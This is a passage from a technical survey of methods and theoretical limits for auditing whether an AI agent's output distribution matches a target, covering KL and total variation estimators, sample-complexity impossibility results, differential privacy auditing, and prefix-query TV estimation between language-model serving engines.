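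| Dimensions | True value | Single classifier | Telescoping | Multinomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200.3 | 21.7 | 136.1 | 203.3 |
| 1 | 355.8 | 20.2 | 208.1 | 360.4 |
| 40 | 20 | 10.9 | 14.5 | 18.8 |
| 40 | 100 | 29.0 | 34.0 | 120.0 |
| 160 | 40 | 21.5 | 34.1 | 38.7 |
| 160 | 136 | 24.9 | 69.3 | 133.6 |
| 320 | 80 | 23.5 | 72.9 | 87.8 |
| 320 | 240 | 24.9 | 100.2 | 217.1 |

The single classifier's estimates are between 20 and 29 nats for every true value from 40 to 356. An auditor who gets an estimate of 22 nats therefore knows that the mismatch is large but has little idea how large. The small spread between repeated runs does not make the estimate more reliable, because the runs share the same error.

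The multinomial estimates are much better, but they are sometimes too high and sometimes too low, and Srivastava and colleagues give no bound on the error. They also found that the choice of auxiliary distributions affects the results considerably. Their scores in these tests were quadratic functions, which include the true log-ratio for Gaussians. When they replaced the Gaussians with heavier-tailed distributions, for which the quadratic form is wrong, the estimates were still close, at 49.0 nats for a true value of 51.3 and 51.0 for 53.8.

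For an agent that writes text, good auxiliary distributions may be hard to find. Joining the first half of an agent's reply to the second half of a target reply usually produces text that is unlikely under either distribution. A classifier can learn to spot the join and so tell the mixed texts from the real ones.

### Following a continuous path

If the number of steps in a telescoping chain grows without limit, the sum of log-ratios becomes an integral. Let p_t be a path of distributions with the agent at t = 0 and the target at t = 1. Then

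log( p*(y) / π(y) ) = ∫₀¹ ∂ₜ log p_t(y) dt

The integrand is the time score, the rate at which the log-probability of y changes along the path. In the Gaussian example, if the mean moves at a steady speed, the time score is 0.1S − 100t. For an agent outcome with S = 0, it falls from 0 to −100 and averages −50, so log π/p* is 50, the correct value.

A network learns the time score from samples taken along the path. It can't be trained directly to minimize the squared difference between its output and the true time score, because the true score is unknown. *Density Ratio Estimation with Conditional Probability Paths* (2025) instead conditions on extra information that makes each intermediate distribution Gaussian, so the network can train on an exact formula for that distribution's time score. *A Minimum Variance Path Principle* (2026) chooses the path to reduce the variance.

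The auditor then has to evaluate the network at many values of t for each outcome, because using too few can ruin the estimate. *Diffusion Secant Alignment for Score-Based Density Ratio Estimation* (2025) compared methods that used only two evaluations per outcome. One earlier method had a root-mean-square error of about 17 nats when the true value was 20 nats, and another had an error of about 22 nats when the true value was 40. The new method's error at 40 nats was 0.85 nats.

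*One-Step Score-Based Density Ratio Estimation* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reduces the number of evaluations to one. Its network outputs weights for a fixed set of functions of t with precomputed integrals, so the integral becomes a weighted sum. On real tabular data, this was up to 68 times faster than methods that needed 75 evaluations, with competitive accuracy.

Intermediate distributions make the ratio easier to learn, but the distance between agent and target still limits how precise an estimate based on it can be. In *Estimating Implicit Expected Log Density Ratios*, Amalanshu, Squires and colleagues (2026) consider an auditor who knows the ratio exactly and averages its logarithm over N samples from some other, unknown distribution. If her 95% confidence interval is to be valid whatever that distribution is, then with probability at least 60% its width must be at least 2/N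 times the average of KL(agent‖target) and KL(target‖agent). For the Gaussian example and 100 samples, that minimum width is 1 nat. Amalanshu and colleagues call this bound weak and expect real intervals to be much wider.

### When the target is known up to a constant

All these methods need samples from the target. An auditor whose target comes from a reward often has none, but can compute p*(y) up to the constant Z. *Density Ratio Estimation with Stein Displacement Fields* (Liu, 2026) shows how to learn the ratio in this case from agent samples alone, if the outcomes are continuous.

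The method uses the target's score, s(y) = ∇ log p*(y), which points in the direction where the target's density rises fastest. The constant Z disappears when one takes this gradient. Let v(y) be a displacement field, which assigns to every outcome a direction and distance to move. The Stein operator turns the field into a number at each outcome:

Av(y) = s(y)·v(y) + ∇·v(y)

The last term is the divergence of the field, which measures how much nearby displacements spread apart. Under mild conditions, Av averages exactly zero over the target for any v. Putting f = Av into the Donsker–Varadhan formula with agent and target exchanged therefore removes the average over the target:

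KL(p*‖π) ≥ −log E_π[ e^(Av) ]

The auditor searches for the v that maximizes the right-hand side, and J denotes that maximum. Her estimate of log π/p* is then −Av − J, which she can average over agent outcomes to estimate the agent-to-target KL. The bound is on the target-to-agent KL.

In the Gaussian example, the best field moves every coordinate by −0.1, which carries the target onto the agent. This gives −Av = 100 − 0.1S, and with exact averages J is 50. But with 100 agent samples J is about 80, because the samples again miss the largest values of e^(Av). The auditor would report a target-to-agent KL of 80 nats and an agent-to-target KL of 20, although both are 50 and her field is exactly right. Liu warns that the value computed from samples is not guaranteed to be a lower bound.

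Liu tested the method mainly as a way to repair models. In one test, a classifier could tell a model's samples from the correct ones 72.4% of the time before the correction and 52.3% afterwards, where 50% is guessing. With retraining on 100,000 new simulations, the figure was 51.1%. These results show that the learned field is useful, but they do not measure how accurate a KL estimate is. Liu also notes that a simple field may not be able to move probability between separate regions, so an auditor could miss an agent that neglects one of them.

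### A ratio that cannot explode

Xu, Wei and Ma (2025), in *Distributional Evaluation of Generative Models via Relative Density Ratio*, compare the target with an equal mixture of target and agent instead of with the agent alone:

r(y) = p*(y) / ( ½p*(y) + ½π(y) )

This relative density ratio lies between 0 and 2. It is 1 where the agent and target agree, near 0 where the agent produces an outcome far too often, and near 2 where the agent produces it far too rarely. It equals twice the probability that an ideal classifier assigns to "target", so it is the easiest part of the classifier's output to learn.

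Xu and colleagues want to know where a generative model differs from its data. They think testing for an exact match is of little use, since with enough samples the test will always find a difference. Because r(y) gives a value for every outcome, an auditor can sort the outcomes by it and look for features shared by those with extreme values. On images of handwritten digits, they found that even models with realistic and varied output concentrated on certain regions of the data.

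However, a bounded ratio compresses large mismatches. An outcome that the agent produces 1,000 times too often has r = 0.002, and one produced a million times too often has r = 0.000002. In the second case, the true log-ratio is 13.8 nats, but an auditor whose estimate of r is too high by only 0.001 will calculate 7.6 nats.

The overall score that Xu and colleagues recommend has the same limitation. It is the squared Hellinger distance between the target and the mixture, which cannot exceed 0.293. The Gaussian pair at 50 nats scores almost 0.293, and so would a pair at 500 nats. The score is finite and stable for targets with strict prohibitions, but it gives rare violations very little weight. An agent that gives a forbidden outcome 1% probability and otherwise matches its target scores only 0.0025, although its agent-to-target KL is infinite.

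### Why a training discriminator is poor evidence

Developers often train a model against a classifier of this kind. In a generative adversarial network (GAN), a discriminator learns to tell the model's outputs from real data, while the model learns to produce outputs that the discriminator classifies as real. The developer can then estimate the KL from the discriminator's scores without training another classifier, and might offer the estimate as evidence that the model matches its target.

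Researchers found early on that these estimates were unreliable. *Comparison of Maximum Likelihood and GAN-based training of Real NVPs* (2017) used models with computable probabilities, so it could compare a discriminator's estimate with an unbiased one. The discriminator's estimate was too low, and it represented large KLs badly.

Rosca, Lakshminarayanan and Mohamed (2018), in *Distribution Matching in Variational Inference*, measured the problem in more detail using image models that encode each picture as a list of numbers. They estimated the KL from the distribution of these codes to a standard reference distribution. For a model of coloured digits, a computationally intensive numerical calculation gave 12.3 nats. Three classifiers gave 2.3, 3.1 and 3.3 nats, and a fourth, with noise added inside the network, gave 25,812.8. For a model of faces, the numerical calculation gave 100.3 nats.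 Six classifiers gave between 14.8 and 19.0, and one with added noise gave 720,140.9.

A further experiment tested whether such a classifier could still guide training, using Gaussians whose true KL could be calculated. In 1 and 10 dimensions, the true KL fell during training even though the classifier's estimate of it was wrong. Training was unreliable in 100 dimensions and failed in 1,000, where the classifier had 100 million parameters.

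An inaccurate KL estimate can still be useful for training, which depends mainly on the direction of the gradient. In the Gaussian example, the classifier with the score 25 − 0.05S gives an estimate of half the true KL. Its gradient is also half the right size, but it still pushes every coordinate of the agent's mean towards the target. Srivastava and colleagues later noted that classifier-based ratios have been very successful for reducing a divergence, even in high dimensions, but are much worse for measuring one between well-separated distributions.

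Some divergences can rise while the discriminator loss improves. *On the Discrimination-Generalization Tradeoff in GANs* (2017) discusses experiments in which a model's GAN loss improved while the probability it assigned to real data fell, which means the target-to-agent KL was rising.

A discriminator that took part in training is also less trustworthy because it was trained against a model that kept changing, so it is rarely the best classifier for the final version. The model has also learned to produce outputs that this particular discriminator classifies as coming from the target. If the discriminator uses only whether the purchasing agent asked its owner, it will miss an agent that asks as often as intended but always buys from the same seller, just as the audit that checked only permission did.

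An auditor should therefore test one fixed version of the agent, draw fresh outcomes from it and train her own classifier. She needs one batch of samples for training, another for choosing the classifier's settings and a third for the final estimate. The classifier should take the complete outcomes as input and preferably have a different design from the discriminator, so the two are less likely to miss the same features.

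She can also test her estimator on problems with known answers. Two separate batches of target samples should give a KL of about 0. If she then removes from one batch every outcome in a category that holds half of the target's probability, the KL from that batch's distribution to the full target is log 2, or about 0.69 nats. If she instead keeps only a category that holds a thousandth of the target's probability, the KL is about 6.9 nats. An estimator that gets these cases wrong is unlikely to do better on the agent. Even if it passes, it may miss a subtler mismatch, because a classifier that overlooks the relevant feature will estimate a KL of zero, as it would for a perfect match.

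## What finite samples can and cannot prove about KL

Estimators that rely on samples alone fail when rare outcomes matter or when the outcome space is too large. Several theorems show that no sample-based estimator can fully solve this problem. An auditor who can only sample from the agent can prove that it is very far from its target if she knows the target's probabilities, but even then she cannot prove that it is close without further assumptions.

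### The log N limit

To prove that an agent neglects part of its target, the auditor needs a high-confidence lower bound on the target-to-agent KL. She does not know the agent's distribution, so the bound has to be valid for every possible one. McAllester and Stratos (2020), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, proved that such a bound from N samples cannot reliably exceed log N, even if she knows the target completely. The limit is 13.8 nats for a million samples, and proving a KL of 50 nats would take at least e^50 samples, or about 5 × 10^21.

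The proof compares the agent with a slightly altered copy:

1. On each run, the altered agent takes its outcome from the target with probability 1/N. Otherwise it behaves exactly like the original.
2. The altered agent therefore produces every outcome at least 1/N times as often as the target does. The ratio p*/π is at most N everywhere, so its target-to-agent KL is at most log N.
3. With probability (1 − 1/N)^N, the altered agent never draws from the target in N runs. This probability is at least 1/4, and about 37% when N is large. In that case its outcomes have the same distribution as the original agent's.
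4. A valid 95% bound may exceed log N in at most 5% of audits of the altered agent. If it exceeded log N in more than 20% of audits of the original, it would also do so in more than a quarter of 20%, which is 5%, of audits of the altered agent. So it can exceed log N in at most 20% of audits of the original, whatever the true KL is.

With 99% confidence, the same steps give at most 4% of audits.

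Suppose a robot should turn left and right equally often, but always turns left. Its target-to-agent KL is infinite. After seeing a million left turns, an auditor still cannot rule out that the robot turns right three times per million, so she can prove with 95% confidence only that the KL is at least 5.7 nats.

The theorem also applies with the two distributions exchanged. If the auditor knows the target only from M samples, she cannot reliably prove an agent-to-target KL above log M. *Wasserstein Dependency Measure for Representation Learning* (Ozair, Lynch and colleagues, 2019) states the limit for the case where both distributions are available only as samples. With 100 samples of each distribution, no valid method could reliably have given a lower bound above log 100, or 4.6 nats, so the Donsker–Varadhan estimate of 80 nats in the Gaussian example was far from a valid lower bound.

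McAllester and Stratos also explain informally why the Donsker–Varadhan formula has this limit. Suppose the scores lie between 0 and F. The formula gives its highest value, F, when every sample from one distribution scores F and every sample from the other scores 0. But N samples can easily miss an event of probability 1/N, and if outcomes in that event score F, they add e^F/N to the true average inside the logarithm. A cautious auditor has to allow for such an event, which reduces the estimate to F − log(e^F/N), or log N. An earlier paper on a popular neural estimator had claimed that a modest number of samples was enough for an accurate measurement. McAllester and Stratos traced the claim to a mistake in its proof, which applied Hoeffding's inequality to a quantity when it needed a bound on the exponential of that quantity.

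These results limit what can be guaranteed, but an estimate without a guarantee can still be accurate. McAllester and Stratos propose an estimator that is neither an upper nor a lower bound, and in their synthetic tests it did better than the lower-bound methods. The log N limit no longer applies if the auditor can compute the agent's probabilities, because she can then tell the altered agent from the original without waiting for it to draw from the target.

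### Why samples cannot show that KL is small

An identity tester uses samples to decide whether an unknown distribution equals a known one or is at least a stated distance from it, with a limited probability of error in each case. *Which Distribution Distances are Sublinearly Testable?* (Daskalakis, Kamath and Wright, 2017) shows that no finite number of samples is enough when the distance is KL divergence.

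The proof compares two agents against a target that always produces outcome A. The first agent also always produces A, so its KL is 0. The second produces B with a tiny probability δ and A otherwise, so its agent-to-target KL is infinite. Telling them apart takes on the order of 1/δ runs, and δ can be arbitrarily small, so no fixed number of runs is enough for every δ.

One might object that this only works because the target forbids B. But a very small target probability has the same effect. Suppose an agent matches its target except in one run in 10,000, when it emits an outcome to which the target gives probability e^−10,000. That outcome contributes

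0.0001 × log( 0.0001 / e^−10,000 ) ≈ 1 nat

to the agent-to-target KL, and the rest contributes almost nothing. An auditor who runs the agent 10,000 times will miss the outcome with probability 0.9999^10,000, or 37%, and her samples will then look just like a perfect agent's. With 30,000 runs she would miss it only 5% of the time. But another agent could emit an outcome of target probability e^−1,000,000 once in a million runs, and its KL would also be about 1 nat. However many runs she pays for, some agent with a KL of 1 nat will probably pass.

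Probabilities like e^−10,000 are ordinary for long texts. A language model assigns about that probability to a 2,000-token text if each token has a probability of 0.7%. The agent in the example is unusual because it produces one particular text of this kind as often as once in 10,000 runs.

### Sample sizes for other distances

Total variation distance (TV) avoids this problem because a rare fault barely changes it. In the example above, TV is 0.0001. Identity testing for TV is possible, but the number of samples required grows with the number of outcomes, n.

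Daskalakis and colleagues worked out the sample sizes for several distances. These include the Hellinger distance, √(½ Σ(√π − √p*)²), which lies between 0 and 1, and the χ²-divergence, Σ(π − p*)²/p*, which is never smaller than the agent-to-target KL. The table omits constant factors, and its n/log n entries are for a fixed ε.

| What the test must tell apart | Auditor knows the target | Auditor has only target samples |
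|---|---|---|
| Equal, or TV at least ε | √n/ε² | the larger of √n/ε² and n^(2/3)/ε^(4/3) |
| Equal, or Hellinger distance at least ε | √n/ε² | the smaller of n^(3/4)/ε² and n^(2/3)/ε^(8/3) |
| Equal, or KL at least ε² | impossible | impossible |
| Equal, or χ² at least ε² | impossible | impossible |
| χ² at most ε²/4, or TV at least ε | √n/ε² | n/log n |
| KL at most ε²/4, or TV at least ε | n/log n | n/log n |
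| TV at most ε/2, or TV at least ε | n/log n | n/log n |

If an auditor describes each run by 100 yes-or-no features, there are n = 2^100 possible outcomes, and she needs about √n, or 10^15, runs. Collecting them at a million runs a second would take 32 years. If she has only samples from the target, she needs about n^(2/3), or 10^20, runs, which would take about 3 million years. Prefix queries can avoid the need for √n samples when agents act step by step.

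The square root comes from the birthday problem. When the target spreads its probability evenly over a huge number of outcomes, seeing an outcome once gives almost no evidence about whether the agent matches the target, because some outcome had to appear. The evidence comes from repeats. An agent that uses only half of the 2^100 outcomes, evenly, repeats outcomes twice as often as a perfect agent, but neither is likely to repeat one before about 10^15 runs.

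The test that Daskalakis and colleagues use for Hellinger distance and TV makes this precise. The auditor first rejects the agent if too many runs end in outcomes whose target probability is far below 1/n. For each remaining outcome y, she compares the number of times it occurred, N_y, with the number she expected from m runs, and adds up

( (N_y − m p*(y))² − N_y ) / ( m p*(y) )

Subtracting N_y removes the part of the squared difference that chance alone would produce. The sum then has expected value m times the χ²-divergence over these outcomes. It is therefore near zero for a perfect agent, and she rejects if it is above a threshold.

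The last three rows of the table matter in practice because no trained agent matches its target exactly, so a useful test should pass an agent that is nearly right. If the auditor knows the target and "nearly right" means a small χ²-divergence, this tolerance requires no extra samples. If it means a small KL, the number of samples needed rises from √n to n/log n, the same rate as for estimating KL by counting. Daskalakis and colleagues found this surprising, because KL and χ² are almost proportional when two distributions differ only slightly everywhere.

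An auditor with too few samples can miss even very large mismatches. Suppose the target is uniform over 100-bit strings, and the agent picks evenly from a secret, random list of 10^14 of them. Its KL is log(2^100/10^14), or 37 nats. In a million runs, there is only about a 0.5% chance that it repeats a string, and without a repeat the auditor has no evidence against it. McAllester and Stratos prove more generally that no high-confidence lower bound on an agent's entropy, computed from how often outcomes repeat in N samples, can reliably exceed 2 log N by more than a modest constant. The KL to a uniform target is the log of the number of possible outcomes minus the agent's entropy, so a million samples cannot certify that even a perfect agent is within 37 nats of this target.

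### Proving a large mismatch

Proving that an agent is far from a known target can be easy by comparison. Suppose the auditor chooses an event before running the agent, such as a text opening with a particular sentence of about 30 words, and calculates that its probability under the target is e^−100. She then runs the agent 1,000 times, and every text opens with that sentence.

1. If the event's true probability under the agent were below 0.05^(1/1000), or 99.7%, a result this extreme would have a chance of less than 5%. So she has 95% confidence that the probability is at least 99.7%.
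2. Grouping outcomes into "event" and "no event" cannot increase KL, so the KL between these two-outcome distributions is a lower bound on the full agent-to-target KL.
3. With probabilities of 99.7% and e^−100, the two-outcome KL is 0.997 × log(0.997/e^−100) + 0.003 × log 0.003, or about 99.7 nats. A higher agent probability would only increase it.

The auditor has proved with 95% confidence that the KL is at least 99.7 nats, even though the log N limit for 1,000 samples is only 6.9. This doesn't contradict the limit, which applies when she has to estimate from samples how rare an event is under the distribution in the denominator. Here she calculated that probability directly.

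For step 3 she needs to know how the two-outcome KL changes when a probability is uncertain. *Sequential algorithms for testing identity and closeness of distributions* (2022) notes that when the agent's probability is above the target's, the KL rises with the agent's probability and falls as the target's probability rises towards the agent's. She can therefore use a lower bound on the agent's probability and an upper bound on the target's. If she knows the target only up to its normalising constant Z, a lower bound on Z gives her an upper bound on the target's probability.

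The choice of event determines how much she can prove. In the 10,000-number Gaussian example, the true KL is 50 nats, and the sum of the numbers is around 0 for the agent and 1,000 for the target, give or take 100. If the event is "the sum is below 500" and all 100 samples satisfy it, she can prove that the KL is at least 14.5 nats. If the event is "the sum is below 200", typically only 98 of the agent's 100 samples will satisfy it, but she can prove at least 32.6 nats because this event is far rarer under the target than the first.

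She must also be able to calculate the event's total probability under the target. For an opening sentence, she can multiply the target's token probabilities. For an event such as "the plan is dangerous", she would have to add up the probabilities of all dangerous plans.

If she chooses the event after seeing the samples, the proof is invalid. Suppose the target is uniform over 100-bit strings and a perfect agent produces 1,000 different ones. The event "the string is one of these 1,000" has a target probability of about e^−62, and every sample falls in it. Steps 1 to 3 would then appear to prove a KL of about 62 nats for an agent whose KL is zero. As with categories, she can use the data to choose an event if she then tests it on fresh runs.

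### Assumptions that make a small KL provable

The impossibility proof needs outcomes with arbitrarily small target probabilities, so one remedy is to rule these out. Gay, He and colleagues (2025), in *Sampling and Identity-Testing Without Approximate Tensorization of Entropy*, consider a target that gives each of its n outcomes a probability of at least η. To tell a KL of 0 from a KL of at least ε, with an error probability of at most δ in each case, their test takes on the order of

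√n × log(1/η) × log(1/δ) / ε

samples. If an agent passes, the auditor can state with confidence 1 − δ that its KL is below ε.

The formula depends on the floor η only through a logarithm because an outcome that the agent produces with probability w can add at most w log(1/η) to the KL. If an outcome adds ε, the agent must produce it at least once in every log(1/η)/ε runs on average. For 1,000 outcomes, a floor of one in a million, ε = 0.1 and δ = 5%, the formula gives about 13,000 samples, up to a constant factor. Lowering the floor to e^−10,000 raises this to about 9 million.

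This has two drawbacks. The target cannot strictly prohibit anything, since even the worst outcome needs a positive probability. The number of samples required also still includes the factor √n. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^5,000 texts of 1,000 tokens, so the formula requires more than 10^2,500 samples. The test is practical for a short list of categories, but a low KL over those categories does not rule out a mismatch within them.

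A uniform target is the simplest case in which outcome probabilities have a floor. Daskalakis and colleagues note that KL testing then needs on the order of √n samples, where n is the number of outcomes. That is still too many for a large outcome space, and few goals worth specifying require all outcomes to occur equally often.

The auditor could instead assume that the density ratio π/p* never exceeds some number R, as Bu and colleagues did for their counting estimators. Faults she misses then add little to the KL. If an event did not occur in 10,000 runs, she has 95% confidence that its probability is at most 0.0003, so with R = 1,000,000 it adds at most 0.0003 × log 1,000,000, or about 0.004 nats. The assumption limits the effect of rare outcomes, but in a large outcome space she still depends on seeing the same outcomes more than once.

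A bounded ratio is also an assumption about the agent she is auditing, and it can settle much of the question in advance. If she assumes π/p* never exceeds 2, then the KL is at most log 2, or 0.69 nats, before she has even run the agent. She would need some way to verify the bound. Privacy researchers have studied almost exactly this problem.

### The parallel in differential privacy

Differential privacy is a guarantee for programs that publish randomised results from personal data. A program is ε-differentially private if, for any two databases that differ in one person's record, no event is more than e^ε times as likely with one database as with the other. With ε = 0.1, one person's data can make a published result at most about 10.5% more likely. The guarantee bounds the ratio of the two output densities everywhere, while KL averages the logarithm of that ratio.

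Gilbert and McMillan (2018) proved in *Property Testing for Differential Privacy* that outsiders cannot verify a program's privacy guarantee by running it any finite number of times. Suppose a program produces a certain output with probability e^−20.1 for one database and e^−20 for another. The ratio is e^0.1, so the guarantee holds with ε = 0.1. Suppose a second program produces that output with probability e^−20.1 for the first database but e^−40 for the second. The ratio is now e^19.9, which grossly violates the guarantee. Yet the output is so rare in both programs that telling them apart takes on the order of e^20, or about 500 million, runs, and this number grows without limit as the output becomes rarer.

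They also proved that verifying privacy is at least as hard as breaking it. Suppose r runs per database are enough to verify a guarantee, and some program clearly violates it. Then r published results are enough to tell some pair of neighbouring databases apart under that program. An attacker who knows the program takes r results from the unknown database, produces r more from one of the two candidates, and gives both sets to the verifier. The verifier will probably accept if both sets come from the same database, since there is no difference to find, and will probably reject if they come from different ones.

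An auditor can certify from N runs that an agent's mismatch with its target is within some tolerance only if N runs are enough to distinguish the target from every agent clearly outside that tolerance. If one of those agents would look like the target in N runs, the auditor needs more runs or a looser tolerance.

Gilbert and McMillan found that approximate differential privacy, a weaker guarantee, can be verified. It allows an additional failure probability δ, so very rare violations no longer count and it behaves more like TV. For a program with n possible outputs, verifying the guarantee to within an error α takes roughly n/α² runs per database if ε is small. If the owner supplies a full description of the output probabilities, which the verifier need not trust, √n/α² runs are enough. But privacy experts usually want δ to be around 10^−8, and an error of that size makes 1/α² equal to 10^16.

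With such a description, even the strict guarantee can be verified if every output has a probability of at least β, but the number of runs needed grows at least in proportion to 1/β. For KL, it grows only with the logarithm of 1/β. The difference arises because a single rare output can break a guarantee about the largest ratio but may hardly affect an average.

Later work confirmed these limits and looked for assumptions that would relax them. Gorla, Jalouzot and colleagues (2022), in *On the (Im)Possibility of Estimating Various Notions of Differential Privacy*, proved that without assumptions no black-box method can guarantee even an imprecise estimate of ε. A simple histogram method works if the output densities are smooth, meaning they change no faster than a known rate. In one experiment it needed only about 1/400 of the samples that the theory required. But a provider could lie about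 the smoothness as well as about ε. If the estimate contradicts the claimed ε, the provider has probably lied about one of them, but agreement doesn't prove honesty, because a density that is not smooth can also produce it. Gorla and colleagues add a check for smoothness, which works unless the true rate of change is close to the claimed one.

*Auditing Differential Privacy in the Black-Box Setting* (Shi and Ma, 2025) shows that, for any number of samples, if an auditor wrongly rejects private programs at most 5% of the time, some program that violates even a much weaker guarantee will pass at least about 95% of the time. Shi and Ma can limit both wrongful rejections and wrongful passes if the density ratio only rises or only falls as the output increases, as it does for standard methods that add Gaussian or Laplace noise of a fixed size. However, a black-box auditor cannot directly check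 whether the software uses such a method.

Auditing tools therefore look for violations. *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice* (2026) describes the usual procedure. The auditor repeatedly flips a coin to decide whether to include one chosen record, runs the program and uses the output to guess whether the record was included. Her error rates give a lower bound on ε. *DP-Auditorium* (Kong, Muñoz Medina and colleagues, 2023) describes a Google library that also searches for pairs of databases likely to expose a fault. The library detected known bugs and mistakes in the researchers' own code, but no single test was best at finding all of them. Kong and colleagues say that passing the tests is not enough evidence to accept the privacy claim.

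An audit can give strong evidence of a violation. *Practical Auditing of Differentially Private Graph Release Mechanisms* (D'Silva, Nepal and Kanhere, 2026) tested PrivDPR, a published program that turns a real social network into an artificial one with similar statistics. Its developers claimed ε = 0.1. The auditors ran it on pairs of networks that differed only in one member's links. They used 200 runs to choose an event, such as the artificial network having more than a certain number of links, and 200 new runs to bound the event's probability for each network. All six pairs, two of them from real online networks, gave a lower bound on ε above the claimed 0.1 with 99% confidence.

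The fresh runs matter as much here as in the example with 100-bit strings. *Reliable Estimation of Differential Privacy under Selection Bias* (2026) re-examines earlier audits that used the same data to choose the threshold and calculate the bound. In one comparison, the best valid bound was 74% lower than the published one when the theoretical ε was 1, and 12% lower when it was 10.

Privacy auditors also face the log N limit, because they know both distributions only from samples. Even if the event occurred in all of 200 fresh runs on one network and in none of 200 on the other, the method that D'Silva and colleagues use could prove only that ε is at least 3.6. That is enough to refute a claim that ε is 0.1, but not to tell whether the true value is 4 or 400. Someone auditing an agent does not have this problem if they can calculate the target's probabilities.

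Both kinds of auditor need to choose a statistic that reveals the violation. Counting links exposed it in every pair that D'Silva and colleagues reported. They also tried a different statistic on two of those pairs, using the highest number of links of any member for one and a measure of the most central member for the other. Neither revealed a violation, so an auditor who used only those statistics would have missed both.

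Privacy engineers normally get their guarantee from a mathematical proof that a program adds enough noise, and use audits to catch errors in the proof or the code. The developers of a trained agent usually have no comparable proof that its outcomes follow the target, so an auditor who finds no mismatch can't rely on a proof to rule one out.

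## Testing total variation distance with richer queries

An auditor who can only run the agent cannot certify that the KL is small. Certifying that the total variation distance (TV) is small takes about √k runs when there are k equally likely outcomes. More specific questions, such as prefix queries, can make the TV audit practical even for long texts.

### What TV gains and loses

Small differences in which outcomes are possible barely change TV, but they can make KL infinite. Price and colleagues give two everyday examples. In the first, two language models share the same weights, but one picks each token from its 20 most likely candidates and the other from its 30 most likely. In the second, one version of a model censors swear words. In both cases, one model sometimes writes a text that the other never would.

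If the TV between agent and target is 0.01, one can pair their outputs so that 99% of the pairs are identical. Someone who sees a single output, equally likely to come from either, can correctly name its source with probability at most (1 + TV)/2, which is 50.5% here.

The drawback is that rare disasters barely change TV. An audit accurate to within 0.05 cannot distinguish an agent that wipes its owner's disk once in 10,000 runs from a perfect one.

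TV has no chain rule either. Take the purchasing agent that buys unasked 20% of the time when the target is 1%.

| Independent purchases | Agent-to-target KL | TV |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.43 | 0.19 |
| 20 | 8.6 | 0.91 |
| 40 | 17.1 | 0.98 |

As the mismatch grows, total variation distance (TV) approaches 1 and then barely changes, so it cannot distinguish a large mismatch from a much larger one. Adding up the TVs of the individual steps gives only an upper bound on the TV of the whole sequence. For 20 purchases that bound is 3.8, which is useless because TV never exceeds 1.

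### Estimating TV between two language models

Price and colleagues found ways to estimate TV, despite its lack of a chain rule, for models that generate n tokens one at a time. The auditor sends prefix queries to both the agent and the target. The number of queries needed depends on what each query returns. In the table, K is the largest number of tokens that can come next, ε is the permitted error in TV, and the formulas leave out constants and logarithmic factors. The last column uses n = 1,000, K = 20 and ε = 0.05.

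| A query returns | Queries needed | Example |
|---|---|---|
| One sampled token | n²K/ε² | 8 billion |
| The exact probability of every token | n/ε² | 400,000 |
| Probabilities with relative noise σ | (n + n²σ²)/ε² | 544,000 if σ = 0.019 |

The best earlier method for sampled tokens needed about n³m/ε⁵ queries, where m is the size of the whole vocabulary. For the Qwen models, which have a vocabulary of 151,643 tokens, that is about 5 × 10^20 queries.

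With exact probabilities, the auditor proceeds as follows:

1. She draws N texts from the agent.
2. For each text y, she adds up the log-probabilities of its tokens under each model, which gives her the ratio p*(y)/π(y).
3. She records 1 − p*(y)/π(y), or 0 if that number is negative.
4. She averages the N records.

This works because TV is the total excess π − p* over the outcomes the agent produces too often. An unrequested purchase scores 1 − 0.01/0.20 = 0.95 and a requested one scores 0, so the average is 0.2 × 0.95 = 0.19, the correct TV. A forbidden outcome scores 1, whereas it would make KL infinite.

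Every score lies between 0 and 1, so by Hoeffding's inequality 600 texts are enough for an error of at most 0.05 with 90% confidence, regardless of the texts' length or the number of possible texts. Each token takes one query to write and one to score under each model, for a total of 1.8 million queries. The auditor needs the target's actual probabilities, because she cannot compute the ratio in step 2 if she knows the target only up to its normalising constant Z.

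In the worst case, no other method that uses exact probabilities needs far fewer queries. Price and colleagues prove this with pairs of models that agree until the last token of a hidden continuation, where they either still agree or differ completely. To learn whether the models differ there, the auditor has to follow the continuation almost to its end, which takes about n queries. She needs about 1/ε² such answers to estimate how often the models differ.

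### When the probabilities are sampled or noisy

If a query returns only a sampled token, the auditor must estimate each probability by repeating the query. She then multiplies 1,000 such estimates together, and a token that never came up in the repeats makes the whole product zero. Price and colleagues therefore draw half the texts from each model and average

|π(y) − p*(y)| / (π(y) + p*(y))

This average also equals TV, and each term stays between 0 and 1 even when the estimates are poor.

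Scoring every text accurately would take about n²K/ε⁴ queries, or 3.2 trillion in the example. A technique called multilevel Monte Carlo reduces this number. The auditor scores many texts roughly, using few repeats. She then computes both a rough score and a more careful one for a smaller number of texts, and uses the average difference to correct the rough result. The two scores of the same text are usually close, so their difference varies little and a few texts suffice. Further levels refine the correction in the same way, which brings the total down to about 8 billion queries. Nobody knows whether the factor n² is necessary, since the proven lower limit grows only in proportion to n.

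Sampling alone works poorly on real models. In a typical 500-token text, the least likely token had a probability of about 0.0008, so the auditor would need more than 1,000 samples at every position to see it. Price and colleagues conclude that an auditor needs the probabilities themselves when the models differ partly on unlikely tokens.

Those probabilities are often noisy, because a server processes many users' requests together and the grouping slightly changes the arithmetic. Noise makes TV look too large, since the formula takes absolute differences, so errors in opposite directions do not cancel. Averaging repeated queries removes the noise. In one test, Price and colleagues compared several software routines for the same step of the model's calculation. Two settings that actually used the same routine seemed to differ at first, but with more repeats their estimated TV fell to the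 level found when comparing a routine with itself. For two routines that did differ, the estimate settled at a positive value.

### Two engines serving the same weights

Price and colleagues then estimated the TV between vLLM and SGLang, two widely used programs for serving language models. Both ran the same small model, Qwen3-0.6B, choosing each token from the 20 most likely. Each generated 512 continuations of 500 tokens from a prompt asking for a story about a robot learning to paint. The estimate was 0.586.

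That is a large distance for identical weights, and it comes from small differences that add up. The two programs' log-probabilities for a token typically differed by about 0.05. If these differences are independent, their sum over 500 tokens is typically about 1.1, so one program can easily give a text three times the probability the other does. About half of the measured TV came from texts containing a token that was in one program's top 20 but not the other's. For those texts, an estimate of KL would be infinite.

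The result depended heavily on the conditions:

| What changed | Estimated TV |
|---|---|
| Nothing (story prompt, top 20 tokens) | 0.59 |
| Top 5 tokens | 0.86 |
| Top 100 tokens | 0.45 |
| A coding prompt | 0.37 |
| Same texts, scored in batches of 256 | 0.36 |
| Same texts, scored in batches of 1,024 | 0.42 |

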